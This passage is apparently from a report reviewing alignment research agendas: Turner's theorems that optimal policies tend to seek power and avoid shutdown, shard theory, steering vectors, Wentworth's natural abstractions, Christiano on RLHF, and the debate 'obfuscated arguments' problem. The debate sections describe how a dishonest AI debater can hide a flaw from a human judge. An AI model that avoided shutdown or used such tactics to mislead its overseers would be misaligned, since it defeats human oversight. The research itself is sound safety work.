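E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D. V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

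Suppose an agent in state s can move to any of three end states, which it can never leave. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent moves to an end state with reward r, its total discounted reward is γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr / (1 − γ). POWER multiplies this total by (1 − γ) / γ, which gives r. An optimal agent picks the best end state, so the POWER of s is the expected value of the largest of the three rewards. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. A state that leads to only one end state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. With k end states, POWER is k / (k + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

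A robot at a junction illustrates how this affects behaviour. Turning left leads to shutdown, a single end state, and turning right leads to the state with three end states. If the robot cares enough about the long run, it will head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions. (This 3/4 is a probability, and it matches the POWER score only by coincidence.) If the robot cares only about its next reward, neither direction is favoured, and the figure drops to one half.

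The general theorem doesn't need uniform rewards, because it relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four outcomes, swapping shutdown's reward with that of an end state on the right produces a function that makes turning right optimal. There are three such swaps, so functions that favour the right outnumber those that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever one branch of an environment contains a copy of another branch along with further options. A designer can still make shutdown optimal by writing a reward function that rewards only shutdown. "Most reward functions" means most of the functions that such swaps can produce.

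The result covers less than some readers supposed. One LessWrong commenter argued that it deals with only one common subgoal, self-preservation, in the sense of avoiding end states. An earlier version included a theorem that far-sighted agents will usually acquire resources, but the commenter noted that this is only a conjecture in the later version. Philosophers have since criticized the theorems too.

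### Optimal policies and trained ones

This proof doesn't involve training. The robot at the junction turns right for three-quarters of randomly drawn reward functions, but developers choose a reward function for a purpose, such as getting a robot to shut down on command.

Training also doesn't reliably find the optimal policy for whatever reward the developers choose. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.6 and the best end state on the right gives 0.9. The optimal policy is to turn right. But if the robot happens to turn left in its early trials and gets 0.6 each time, training may strengthen that habit before the robot discovers the 0.9. The theorem is still true in this case, but using it to predict the robot's behaviour would give the wrong answer. Conversely, a robot whose reward favours shutdown might learn to avoid it, so this gap between optimal and trained behaviour is not evidence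 that trained systems are safe.

Turner made the general point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever internal processes led to it. The trained system may come to seek reward, but it may also develop other motives that happened to earn reward during training. Calling the reward function the agent's goal hides the question of which motives the agent actually learned.

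Turner and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap in their introduction, where they limit their claims to optimal policies and say they expect future work to extend the theory to learned ones. But they also describe an optimal policy's total reward as a measure of the agent's ability to achieve its goal, which is the confusion Turner later criticized. He had gone further in a comment he wrote while the work was in progress. He considered a generally intelligent agent trained on many small tasks, and argued that his theorems proved that seeking power was probably the best way to solve them. The agent might therefore notice the general idea of power and start to pursue it, he wrote. The theorems support his claim about the best way to solve the tasks, but not his prediction about what the agent would learn.

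He narrowed the gap in a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2022. The proof replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the decision process from one outcome to another. For example, if more outcomes lie on the right than on the left, most settings will send the agent right. The proof covers agents that often make mistakes, agents that settle for a good enough result, and even agents that try to do as badly as possible. It covers systems trained by reinforcement learning only under extra assumptions, and Turner has said it's hard to draw practical conclusions about trained policies from it. When he announced the paper, he wrote that he had hesitated to share it because he thought it might entrench misguided worries about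 AI systems that maximize a single goal.

By October 2024 he felt "conflicted" about both papers. He was proud of his theorems and still thought the mathematics was elegant, captured meaningful concepts and cut through the informality of 2018. But he thought the papers embodied a "brash, loud confusion" typical of LessWrong at the time, because they treat reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are useful for forecasting what reinforcement learning will produce. Instead, he added disclaimers, and he considered the updated version at least passable.

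His 2024 complaint that a paper with correct proofs might be doing harm is harsher than his 2022 judgement, which was about how he had spent his time. In 2022 he wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, but he listed the papers among his achievements and said that instrumental convergence had been a mystery to him in 2019 and no longer was.

### Krakovna's defence of the power-seeking work

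Soon after Turner published the 2022 post, Krakovna replied that she agreed impact measures weren't very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and that she had also moved on from them. Her agreement carries some weight because she had worked on impact measures too. But she thought understanding power-seeking was pretty useful, and asked why he wished he had stopped sooner.

Turner asked her to imagine a future retrospective that credited his work on power-seeking with solving alignment. He didn't think that would ever happen. He cautioned that it's easy to belittle a line of research by reframing it like this, although he thought the exercise was fair in this case. The caveat deserves more emphasis than he gave it, because very little research in any field would pass such a test, and a researcher who applied it strictly would struggle to justify working on anything.

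Krakovna said that she did find the imagined retrospective plausible, because other researchers might build on the formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives, or with incentives limited to a safe set of options. She also valued the paper for persuading people, and had often sent it to DeepMind colleagues, especially those in reinforcement learning. She said a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro's informal 2008 paper on the same subject.

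Krakovna later tried to make the extension herself in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which uses Turner's formalism to study the set of goals consistent with the feedback an agent received in training. The paper assumes that a trained agent learns a goal from this set. Turner objected that it might not, and Krakovna accepted that the assumption was strong and might not hold, but she still found the set a useful way to think about what an agent might want. Her attempt is some evidence for her view that others could build on the theorems, though it had the same gap.

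Krakovna's point about persuasion held up less well. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Turner cited one of her talks as an example of how people misdescribed his results. She apologized, saying she had wanted a one-sentence summary and hadn't phrased it carefully. If a specialist who had discussed the work with Turner could overstate it in a talk, machine-learning researchers who came across it in a short citation were likely to do the same. The formal proof made the paper persuasive, but also easy to mistake for a proof about real AI systems. Krakovna still found the papers valuable for outreach and used them to support the general claim that instrumental convergence exists.

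### Errors of research choice and social errors

Most of the 2022 post is about mistakes in how Turner worked during the last four years of his PhD, rather than about AUP or POWER. He divides these mistakes into social and non-social ones, and he judges his agendas only in the second group.

Turner's main error in choosing research was working on comfortable, familiar problems. In summer 2019, Filan suggested that he draw up an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable, told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first, and went back to well-defined work "because it felt good to knock out new theorems". He now calls that reasoning a rationalization, and writes that he wasn't ready for the exercise but should have done it anyway.

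He also thinks he hid his pessimism from himself. In 2022 a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, gave him new hope for alignment, and at about the same time he lost faith in older approaches, including AUP. This puzzled him, because he hadn't learned of any specific objection to them. He thought he had clung to the older ideas because he had no others, and could admit how little he believed in them once he had something better. In a later comment he added that he had also come to see, without quite noticing, that much of the standard way of dividing up the alignment problem made no sense. On that account, his loss of faith had an intellectual cause as well as an emotional one.

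One of Turner's social errors was trying to catch up with the general knowledge of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. He studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt he owed a debt. He wanted to seem smart, feared criticism and even worried about upvotes. He also deferred too much. If a comment from a respected researcher confused him, he assumed that he had misread it. He says he fixed this habit in spring 2022. Soon afterwards, by his account, he doubted a textbook claim that dogs salivate at food by instinct. After searching for eight minutes, he found that Pavlov himself had described puppies, raised only on milk, that didn't salivate at the sight of bread or meat.

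One commenter argued that these social errors are mostly a normal part of a PhD. A beginner who finds an expert's work confusing has usually misunderstood it, the commenter said, so deferring is sensible at first and becomes less so with experience. The commenter also worried that newcomers might conclude that they shouldn't try to learn what established researchers know. Responding to a similar objection, Turner said that his motives had been wrong, not his actions. He had studied mathematics because he wanted to be like Yudkowsky, and being praised for it on LessWrong made him more and more the kind of person who acts for that reason. He thinks the same process shapes an AI during training.

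The commenter's criticism doesn't apply to the errors of research choice, which are also more useful to someone choosing an agenda. Turner's account of them would be more useful if he had said when he should have stopped and what he should have worked on instead. The only alternative he names is Filan's exercise. The two groups of errors may be more closely connected than his headings suggest. Theorems are about the most defensible thing a researcher can publish, so someone who fears criticism has an extra reason to keep proving them.

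### Shard theory

Pope's new idea began with the question of why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves, that is, stimulate their own brains' reward systems directly. Evolution can hardly have prepared people for that temptation, yet people who understand the reward system generally still care about other things. If researchers understood why, they might be able to train an AI that keeps its values in the same way. Within days Turner gave the idea about a 5 percent chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided to promote it even though he thought there was about a 95 percent chance he would look a little silly in the end.

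Turner and Pope developed the idea into shard theory between February and December 2022. The theory holds that a trained network represents abstract features of its situation, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and that training builds circuits that influence decisions when particular features are present. Turner calls these circuits shards. The system's behaviour comes from the combination of all the shards active at the time, so it has no single fixed goal. To predict how someone will behave when they see their mother, for example, one would ask whether the last visit went well and whether they are shy or tired, instead of calculating the best action for some lifelong aim.

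Turner draws a hopeful conclusion from this. A powerful AI with only one goal might pursue it to disaster if the goal were slightly wrong, but some imperfect motives may be tolerable in an AI that has many, as long as the ones that favour human welfare have enough influence. The argument also depends on the good motives keeping their influence as the system becomes more capable, which the general picture of shards doesn't guarantee.

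In 2024 Turner judged shard theory "broadly correct" but regretted how he had presented it. He and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain their starting intuitions, so they never got far into the parts he finds most interesting. He wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, which would have made it easier for others to criticize them and for him to notice his own errors. He also wished he had called it a "shard frame", since it was more a way of looking at AI systems than a finished theory.

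Krakovna had told him much the same early enough for him to act on it. She thought shard theory seemed promising but couldn't tell what it claimed or predicted. She asked what kind of mathematical object a shard was, for instance a policy or a utility function limited to one context, and urged him to write a paper with precise definitions. She said she hadn't understood his power-seeking work either until he wrote a paper about it.

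Turner's own regrets make the verdict "broadly correct" hard to evaluate, because a theory without precise claims is difficult to refute, and its survival is therefore weak evidence for it. Some of the evidence he cites comes from a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese, which he and his colleagues studied in early 2023. They expected to find several goals that depended on the situation, and they did. By changing a single number inside the network, they could often send the mouse to a location of their choice. Their expectation was a real prediction, but it concerned a small network, and Turner admits that shards are much harder to identify in a chatbot.

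Shard theory may also have influenced his verdict on AUP. He called AUP pointless in mid-2022, when he was newly excited about shard theory, and judged it less harshly after the theory had stalled. By September 2024 he was also much less worried about technical alignment in general and expected most of the remaining danger to come from misuse. Neither change involved a new result about AUP.

### Steering vectors

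At the end of 2022 Turner switched to experiments. He wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was advancing quickly, and he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. The researcher Andrew Critch had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't, and to mention the theory only when they asked how he had done it.

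The maze network gave him his opportunity in January 2023. He compared the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. The difference between the two is a list of numbers, which he called the cheese vector. When he subtracted it while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese. He and his students then did something similar with GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. If h is the model's activity at some layer, they replaced it with

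h + c · (h_Love − h_Hate),

where the terms in brackets are its activity on the words "Love" and "Hate", and c sets the strength of the effect. The model's text became more positive without any retraining. In later tests on newer models, Turner and his colleagues reported the best results to date on turning negative text positive and on making text less toxic.

After the cheese experiment, Turner wrote that he was 60 percent confident the method would be a big deal for large language models, though nobody he knew of had tried it on one yet. He later called himself "extremely prescient" and claimed the credit. He cited Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released in 2024 after altering the model's internal activity so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He also noted that the method had inspired dozens of follow-up papers and that some colleagues he respected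 had been sceptical at first.

He deserves some of this credit, since he recorded the forecast early and on little evidence. But "a big deal" has no agreed test, and his 60 percent forecast left a large chance of failure. Golden Gate Claude shows that developers can change what a model talks about, but not that they can make it better at its work. Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to improve Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors at Google DeepMind, and reported a negative result in January 2025.

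## Reviews that keep the agenda: John Wentworth's plan, and Paul Christiano on RLHF and debate

Taylor dropped her agenda after a year, and Turner eventually switched from theorems to experiments. Other researchers have reviewed their agendas and kept them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has reported on the same plan around the end of every year since 2021. In 2023, Paul Christiano reviewed his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and concluded that it had been worth doing. In 2020, he and Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, publicly described a serious problem with debate, a method they had been developing, but did not give up on it.

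Researchers who keep their agenda have an incentive to describe setbacks as changes of direction. Readers can check for this in Wentworth's series because each edition contains forecasts they can compare with the next edition.

### Natural abstraction

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed to first sort out what he called fundamental confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether a physical system contains an agent and what it wants, and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, with a median guess of 10 to 15 years until AGI. He didn't think researchers could reach this goal by testing and improving current systems, just as nobody could reach the moon by improving the range of gliders. He also thought MIRI had made slow progress because it asked how to design a safe AI. He expected that a theory that also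 covered bacteria, cats and markets would be easier to find and check.

Most of his work since then has been about abstraction. His standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. The molecules keep colliding, and every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Soon an observer who didn't know the starting conditions perfectly can say almost nothing about individual molecules. The observer can still use the few quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy and the number of molecules. The same applies to people, aliens and superintelligent machines, so all three should end up with something like the concept of temperature.

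A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would arrive at for this kind of reason. Wentworth expects everyday concepts such as trees and cars to be natural abstractions. If they are, an AI trained on data about the world will contain concepts that people can recognize. Researchers could look for a suitable goal among these concepts, then write it into the part of the AI that searches for plans, a step he calls retargeting the search.

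His main mathematical tool is the natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from the other.
- An observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin 1,000 times. Either can use their own tosses to estimate the coin's bias to within about three percentage points, and once they know the bias, one person's tosses don't help to predict the other's. So the bias is a natural latent. The result of one person's first toss isn't, because it can't be determined from the other person's tosses.

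Wentworth thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, needs a theory like this. Researchers often assume that single neurons, or directions in a network's activity, are the units that represent concepts, and then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. He argues in *The Plan* (2023) that this happens when people pick units because they are easy to measure.

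### Five editions compared

| Edition | What Wentworth expected next | What he reported a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | They "basically didn't happen" |
| 2022 | Algorithms based on a new proof, and a paper; a 40 percent chance that the field would converge on decoding networks' internal language within one or two years | A new framework, natural latents, with no word on the algorithms or the paper |
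| 2023 | A simple product based on an image-generating network, if the tests went well | The product didn't work very well and taught him little |
| 2024 | Another project with an image generator, and a hoped-for three- to fourfold rise in productivity | No word on either; the main focus had shifted |
| 2025 | A new theoretical "foothold" of unknown form | Next edition due at the end of 2026 |

Wentworth had hoped to finish his algorithms and leave engineers to apply them to neural networks. In *The Plan* (2022) he reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had each tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in Conway's Game of Life. He had also spent less time on the work than planned, partly because he accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he called a mistake. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower. He wrote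 that this could be a warning sign of theory losing touch with reality, but that the difference was too small to worry him yet.

Although he had missed the only milestone with a date, he opened that edition by saying that the plan was going "Pretty well!" and that he had become slightly more optimistic. He based this on his own sense of how fast the theory was progressing and on how other researchers, including Christiano, seemed to be converging on the same problem.

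Wentworth did count one experiment from 2022 as a success, a test on an image-generating network that "worked quite well". Two years later a reader asked how this fitted with the failure of the image product. Wentworth replied that the 2022 test used a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that the two projects had succeeded to about the same degree. In between, he had raised his standard for success from moving anything in the picture in any natural way to doing things like moving one person's head. Both descriptions were honest, but someone who read only the 2022 edition would have thought too highly of the method.

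The image product was an editor that would let users change natural latents inside the network. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months on it, always trying the easiest and crudest option. They thought it probably wouldn't work but expected to learn something from the failure. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that they had learned very little and that the project had been a pretty major mistake.

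At the same time, he made a more important admission about his 2021 forecast that alignment research would settle on shared questions and tools within about five years. He had called this a "crucial load-bearing part" of his reasoning, but by the end of 2024, when he also published a post-mortem of the whole field, he had largely given up on it. He lowered the plan's chance of success to below 50 percent and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. Most retrospectives don't include a dated forecast that clearly failed and an estimate revised as a result.

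Wentworth drops other expectations from the series without comment. In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, he revealed that he had privately expected the plan to take eight years, including about three for the core theory. Those three years ended in late 2024. A year later, he and Lorell described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and said they didn't know what the next one would look like. The theory is therefore late, but no edition after 2022 mentions the original schedule. Wentworth did write in 2024 that their results were far beyond what he would have expected from two people in 2020. He also predicted that year that if the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3 models was overblown, another AI winter was likely within a year or so. No winter came in 2025. The 2025 edition didn't say how his timelines had changed, so a reader asked.

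The updates record failed expectations unevenly. The 2022 and 2024 updates identify errors and describe their consequences, and both meet this report's definition of an agenda retrospective. The 2023 and 2025 updates mostly explain the plan and the next problems. In a comment on *The Plan* (2022), one reader wrote that the field had sorely lacked annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they felt optimistic about. The praise seems deserved, since few other researchers have left such a checkable record.

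### Objections to the plan

Some readers of the 2025 edition doubted that the agenda was making any progress. One thought Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples, such as the gas, to a general theory that was therefore too simple and probably useless. The same commenter argued that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not find them natural even if it had a perfectly good concept of a tree. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had. They later said the number might be closer to 1,000, and added that Wentworth was very likely among the top ten people in the world for publicly displayed understanding of alignment.

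The sharpest exchange was about retargeting the search. The second commenter asked what it would take to edit a person so that they spent the rest of their life trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The commenter argued that human values are spread across habits, principles and drives rather than stored in one place, so a small edit would probably wear off or break the person's ability to think. Another reader replied that people can easily make good plans for goals they don't share, which suggests that planning is separate from the goals it serves and could be redirected. After several hours' thought, the second commenter became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem, though not towards human values.

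Wentworth's choice of image networks also drew objections. He considers the field's focus on language models a mistake, because he wants to learn about physical things such as dogs, and text is already a human summary of them. Several interpretability researchers replied that text is much cleaner than pixels and closer to the concepts people think with. Their disagreement bears on his 2022 forecast that interpretability researchers would adopt his way of looking at the problem fairly quickly.

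### Christiano's case for RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and why he still stands behind that decision. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict people's judgements, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Christiano published the review on 25 January, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

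Christiano never thought this would be enough. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and a capable AI might behave well in training and turn on its operators later. He wanted to work on methods that address these problems, such as debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people judge. But those methods also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

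Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and considered a first version with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The project went surprisingly well. Christiano then planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He writes that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. His colleague Geoffrey Irving, who had joined to work on RLHF and then on debate, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

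His main argument for the work is that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. It is hard to persuade engineers that RLHF will eventually fail in some subtle way if nobody has tried it and their models have plenty of cruder faults. Building it also lets researchers observe failures they had previously only argued about. He adds that a lot of older alignment research was necessary only if learning from human judgements needed far too much data, so it was worth finding out early whether it did.

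### How much harm he concedes

Christiano admits that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which speeds up AI development. In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. He estimates that this work contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

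These numbers are small because he counts only the difference his work made. If another company would have adopted RLHF six months later, Christiano would be responsible for only six months of earlier use, however much money RLHF went on to earn. He thought the method would become more important over time, but also that other people would be increasingly certain to develop it.

He also thinks that a delay would have had drawbacks. If nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have been more sudden once they found out. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so time gained earlier is worth less. He compares avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

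Some object that RLHF hides a model's problems without fixing them. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately train them with weak judges to produce realistic failures. He takes most seriously the objection that training on human judgements can't work at all for advanced AI. He writes that this would be a pretty powerful argument against the work if it were true, because most of the benefits would not be real. He doesn't believe it, since almost all the arguments for it concern AI above human level, and nobody knows how far above.

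### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that the timing made Christiano's view hard to understand. As he saw it, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he valued its effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He also doubted that somebody else would soon have done the same, because years had passed between the two releases (he counted one and a half, but it was nearly two and a half) and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. (He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.)

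Christiano replied that several other things had changed. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for the public and was much easier to try than the earlier models, which were intended for developers. The underlying model had also improved, and most people hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 already was. He thought OpenAI could have achieved about the same effect by training the model to imitate good dialogues. As evidence, he cited comparisons in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than its text-davinci-002, trained by imitation.

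Christiano also objected to the $10 billion claim. He wrote that Habryka could make a similar argument about OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's decision to invest, Google's decision not to scale up its models earlier, and many other events, and that together such claims would explain far more than 100 percent of the variation in AI investment. He argued that people were going to find out what language models could do eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He described this as a lasting disagreement between them, since he thinks underlying trends matter more and Habryka thinks history depends more on particular events.

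Christiano's comparison of the two models is good evidence that RLHF wasn't a huge technical leap. It is weaker evidence about the commercial effect, because nobody released an otherwise identical ChatGPT without RLHF for comparison. Habryka's more damaging point was about past forecasts. As he remembered it, Christiano and others had argued before ChatGPT that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially, because otherwise researchers with commercial aims would already have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering the details. If he was right, the review should have listed this as a failed prediction, and it doesn't.

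Christiano's reasoning also applies to the benefits. If other people were certain to develop RLHF, they would also have fixed the basic faults that it fixes, so his early work gets credit only for making this happen sooner. His position is consistent only if an early start helps safety research more than it helps companies build stronger systems. He conceded something close to this in a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only afterwards. That weakens the case for having started in 2017, and he should have included it in the main text.

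### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

RLHF was supposed to lead to other methods, including debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Each debater supports its answer with smaller claims, and the other disputes one of them. The debate then turns to that claim, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge therefore follows only one chain of claims in what may be an enormous argument.

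Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 1,024-step argument with exactly one wrong step. If the honest debater knows which step is wrong, it can point to the half of the argument that contains it, then the quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only the flawed step to check. Researchers therefore hoped that debate would let people supervise reasoning far too long for them to read.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a debate in which neither debater knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has a good argument for the opposite, but it has to guess which half of the argument to attack in each round. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. A judge who checks 20 of the argument's 1,024 steps at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw.

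Suppose instead that the long argument is correct, but a dishonest opponent insists it contains a mistake. The judge again checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be correct or flawed should now give it only a 50.5 percent probability of being correct, so the check provides almost no evidence. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

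They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The honest debater shows with a mathematical test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than running the test, but they think other cases are harder to spot.

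They also give a method the dishonest debater can use. It chooses a smaller claim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if its answer were correct, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is again 1 in 1,024. So the debater has almost certainly included a false claim that it can build on, without knowing which one.

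### What the human experiments showed

Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track. Their early debates failed in simpler ways, and they changed the rules to address each failure.

| Tactic of the dishonest debater | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate moves to one of them |
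| Making true claims that together mislead | The debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
| Changing the meaning of a statement later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from when it made the statement |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |

They also changed how debaters earn points for probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while its opponent says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the outcome, the opponent wins 98 times out of 100. A scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes gives the honest debater the higher average score. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater averages −0.098 and its opponent −0.184.

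None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments they examined were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which was probably too much to expect.

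Their evidence is a set of worked examples, without win rates or a count of how often judges were fooled. The examples show that people can use the tactic, but not how often a trained AI would find it. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play is too hard to compute. The experiments then showed that ordinary people, arguing in plain language, can create such situations on purpose.

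The result also limits where the earlier theorems apply. In the original theory of debate, a judge with modest computing power could get correct answers to every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano had extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters' computing power is limited too, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check with the help of random choices.

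Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". They thought debate might still help people judge arguments too large to follow alone, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. For example, an expert can be right to feel 90 percent sure from long experience they could never write out for a layperson. They thought researchers would need ways to trust what models learn from data, and that machine-learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study this than more debates between people. In April 2021 Barnes discussed one such idea, imitative generalization, on the podcast AXRP as a possible addition to debate.

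### Work on the problem since then

Few people took the result as a reason to abandon debate. Soon afterwards, another alignment researcher replied in a post that called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. In 2023, Christiano still described debate as a plausible approach for mildly superhuman AI.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) traces the problem to a difference in length. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that another AI could check, while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out. Debate has to use the short version as a guide to the long one, and natural ways of doing this let a dishonest debater hide a flaw.

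In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example with 1,024 steps, it could give every step a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, which multiplies out to only a 37 percent chance that the whole argument holds. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't say which probability is wrong.

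The same move could be used to cast doubt on a correct argument, so the guarantee depends on a stability assumption, that the honest prover has an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Barnes and Christiano had already allowed for a similar exception, and their question of how many important decisions are supported by such arguments remains open. One commenter was very impressed with the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. Another thought the practical value of debate would depend on how expensive it is to train models with it.

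### What would have made them stop

Barnes and Christiano had the clearest standard for success. They wanted debate rules under which the correct answer wins whenever a person could understand each step of the argument for it, however long the argument is. A single kind of dishonest argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one would defeat that aim. When they found one, they gave up the aim and recommended against further human experiments, but kept a weaker version of debate. Taylor had stopped partly because her problems had no such standard.

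In his review of RLHF, Christiano names one thing that would have changed his mind: proof that training on human judgements can't work for advanced AI. Such proof was impossible to produce in 2017 and still didn't exist in 2023. A large effect on the speed of AI development would also have counted against the work, but any estimate of that effect depends on what other companies would have done. ChatGPT was about the strongest commercial evidence he was likely to see, and he could attribute it to other causes. He had also left the project two years earlier, so the review could affect only whether he regretted the work and what he recommended to others.

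Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that he wouldn't change strategy much unless AGI were about 18 to 24 months away, in which case he would put something together from whatever he understood. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he explained that he doesn't try to make any particular plan happen. He works on bottlenecks, which are problems that would block many different plans, so his daily research hardly changed when he stopped aiming directly at human values in 2022.

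This is a sensible way to choose problems under uncertainty, but it makes the agenda very hard to refute. The Game of Life tests, the image editor and the hope of a shared paradigm all failed, and each time Wentworth still considered abstraction the main bottleneck. When a reader reminded him in 2024 of his own warning about theory getting ahead of practice, he answered that the practical difficulties had been roughly what he expected. He worried more that findings about today's networks wouldn't apply to future ones. A lower chance of success isn't a reason to stop if he thinks every alternative is worse. But he could say what would persuade him that abstraction isn't the bottleneck, for example if networks with different designs, trained on the same data, used very different concepts. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* proposes nearly the same comparison to learn what natural abstractions look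 like, but it doesn't say what he would do if the concepts differed.

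## Which forum norms reward admitting a mistake

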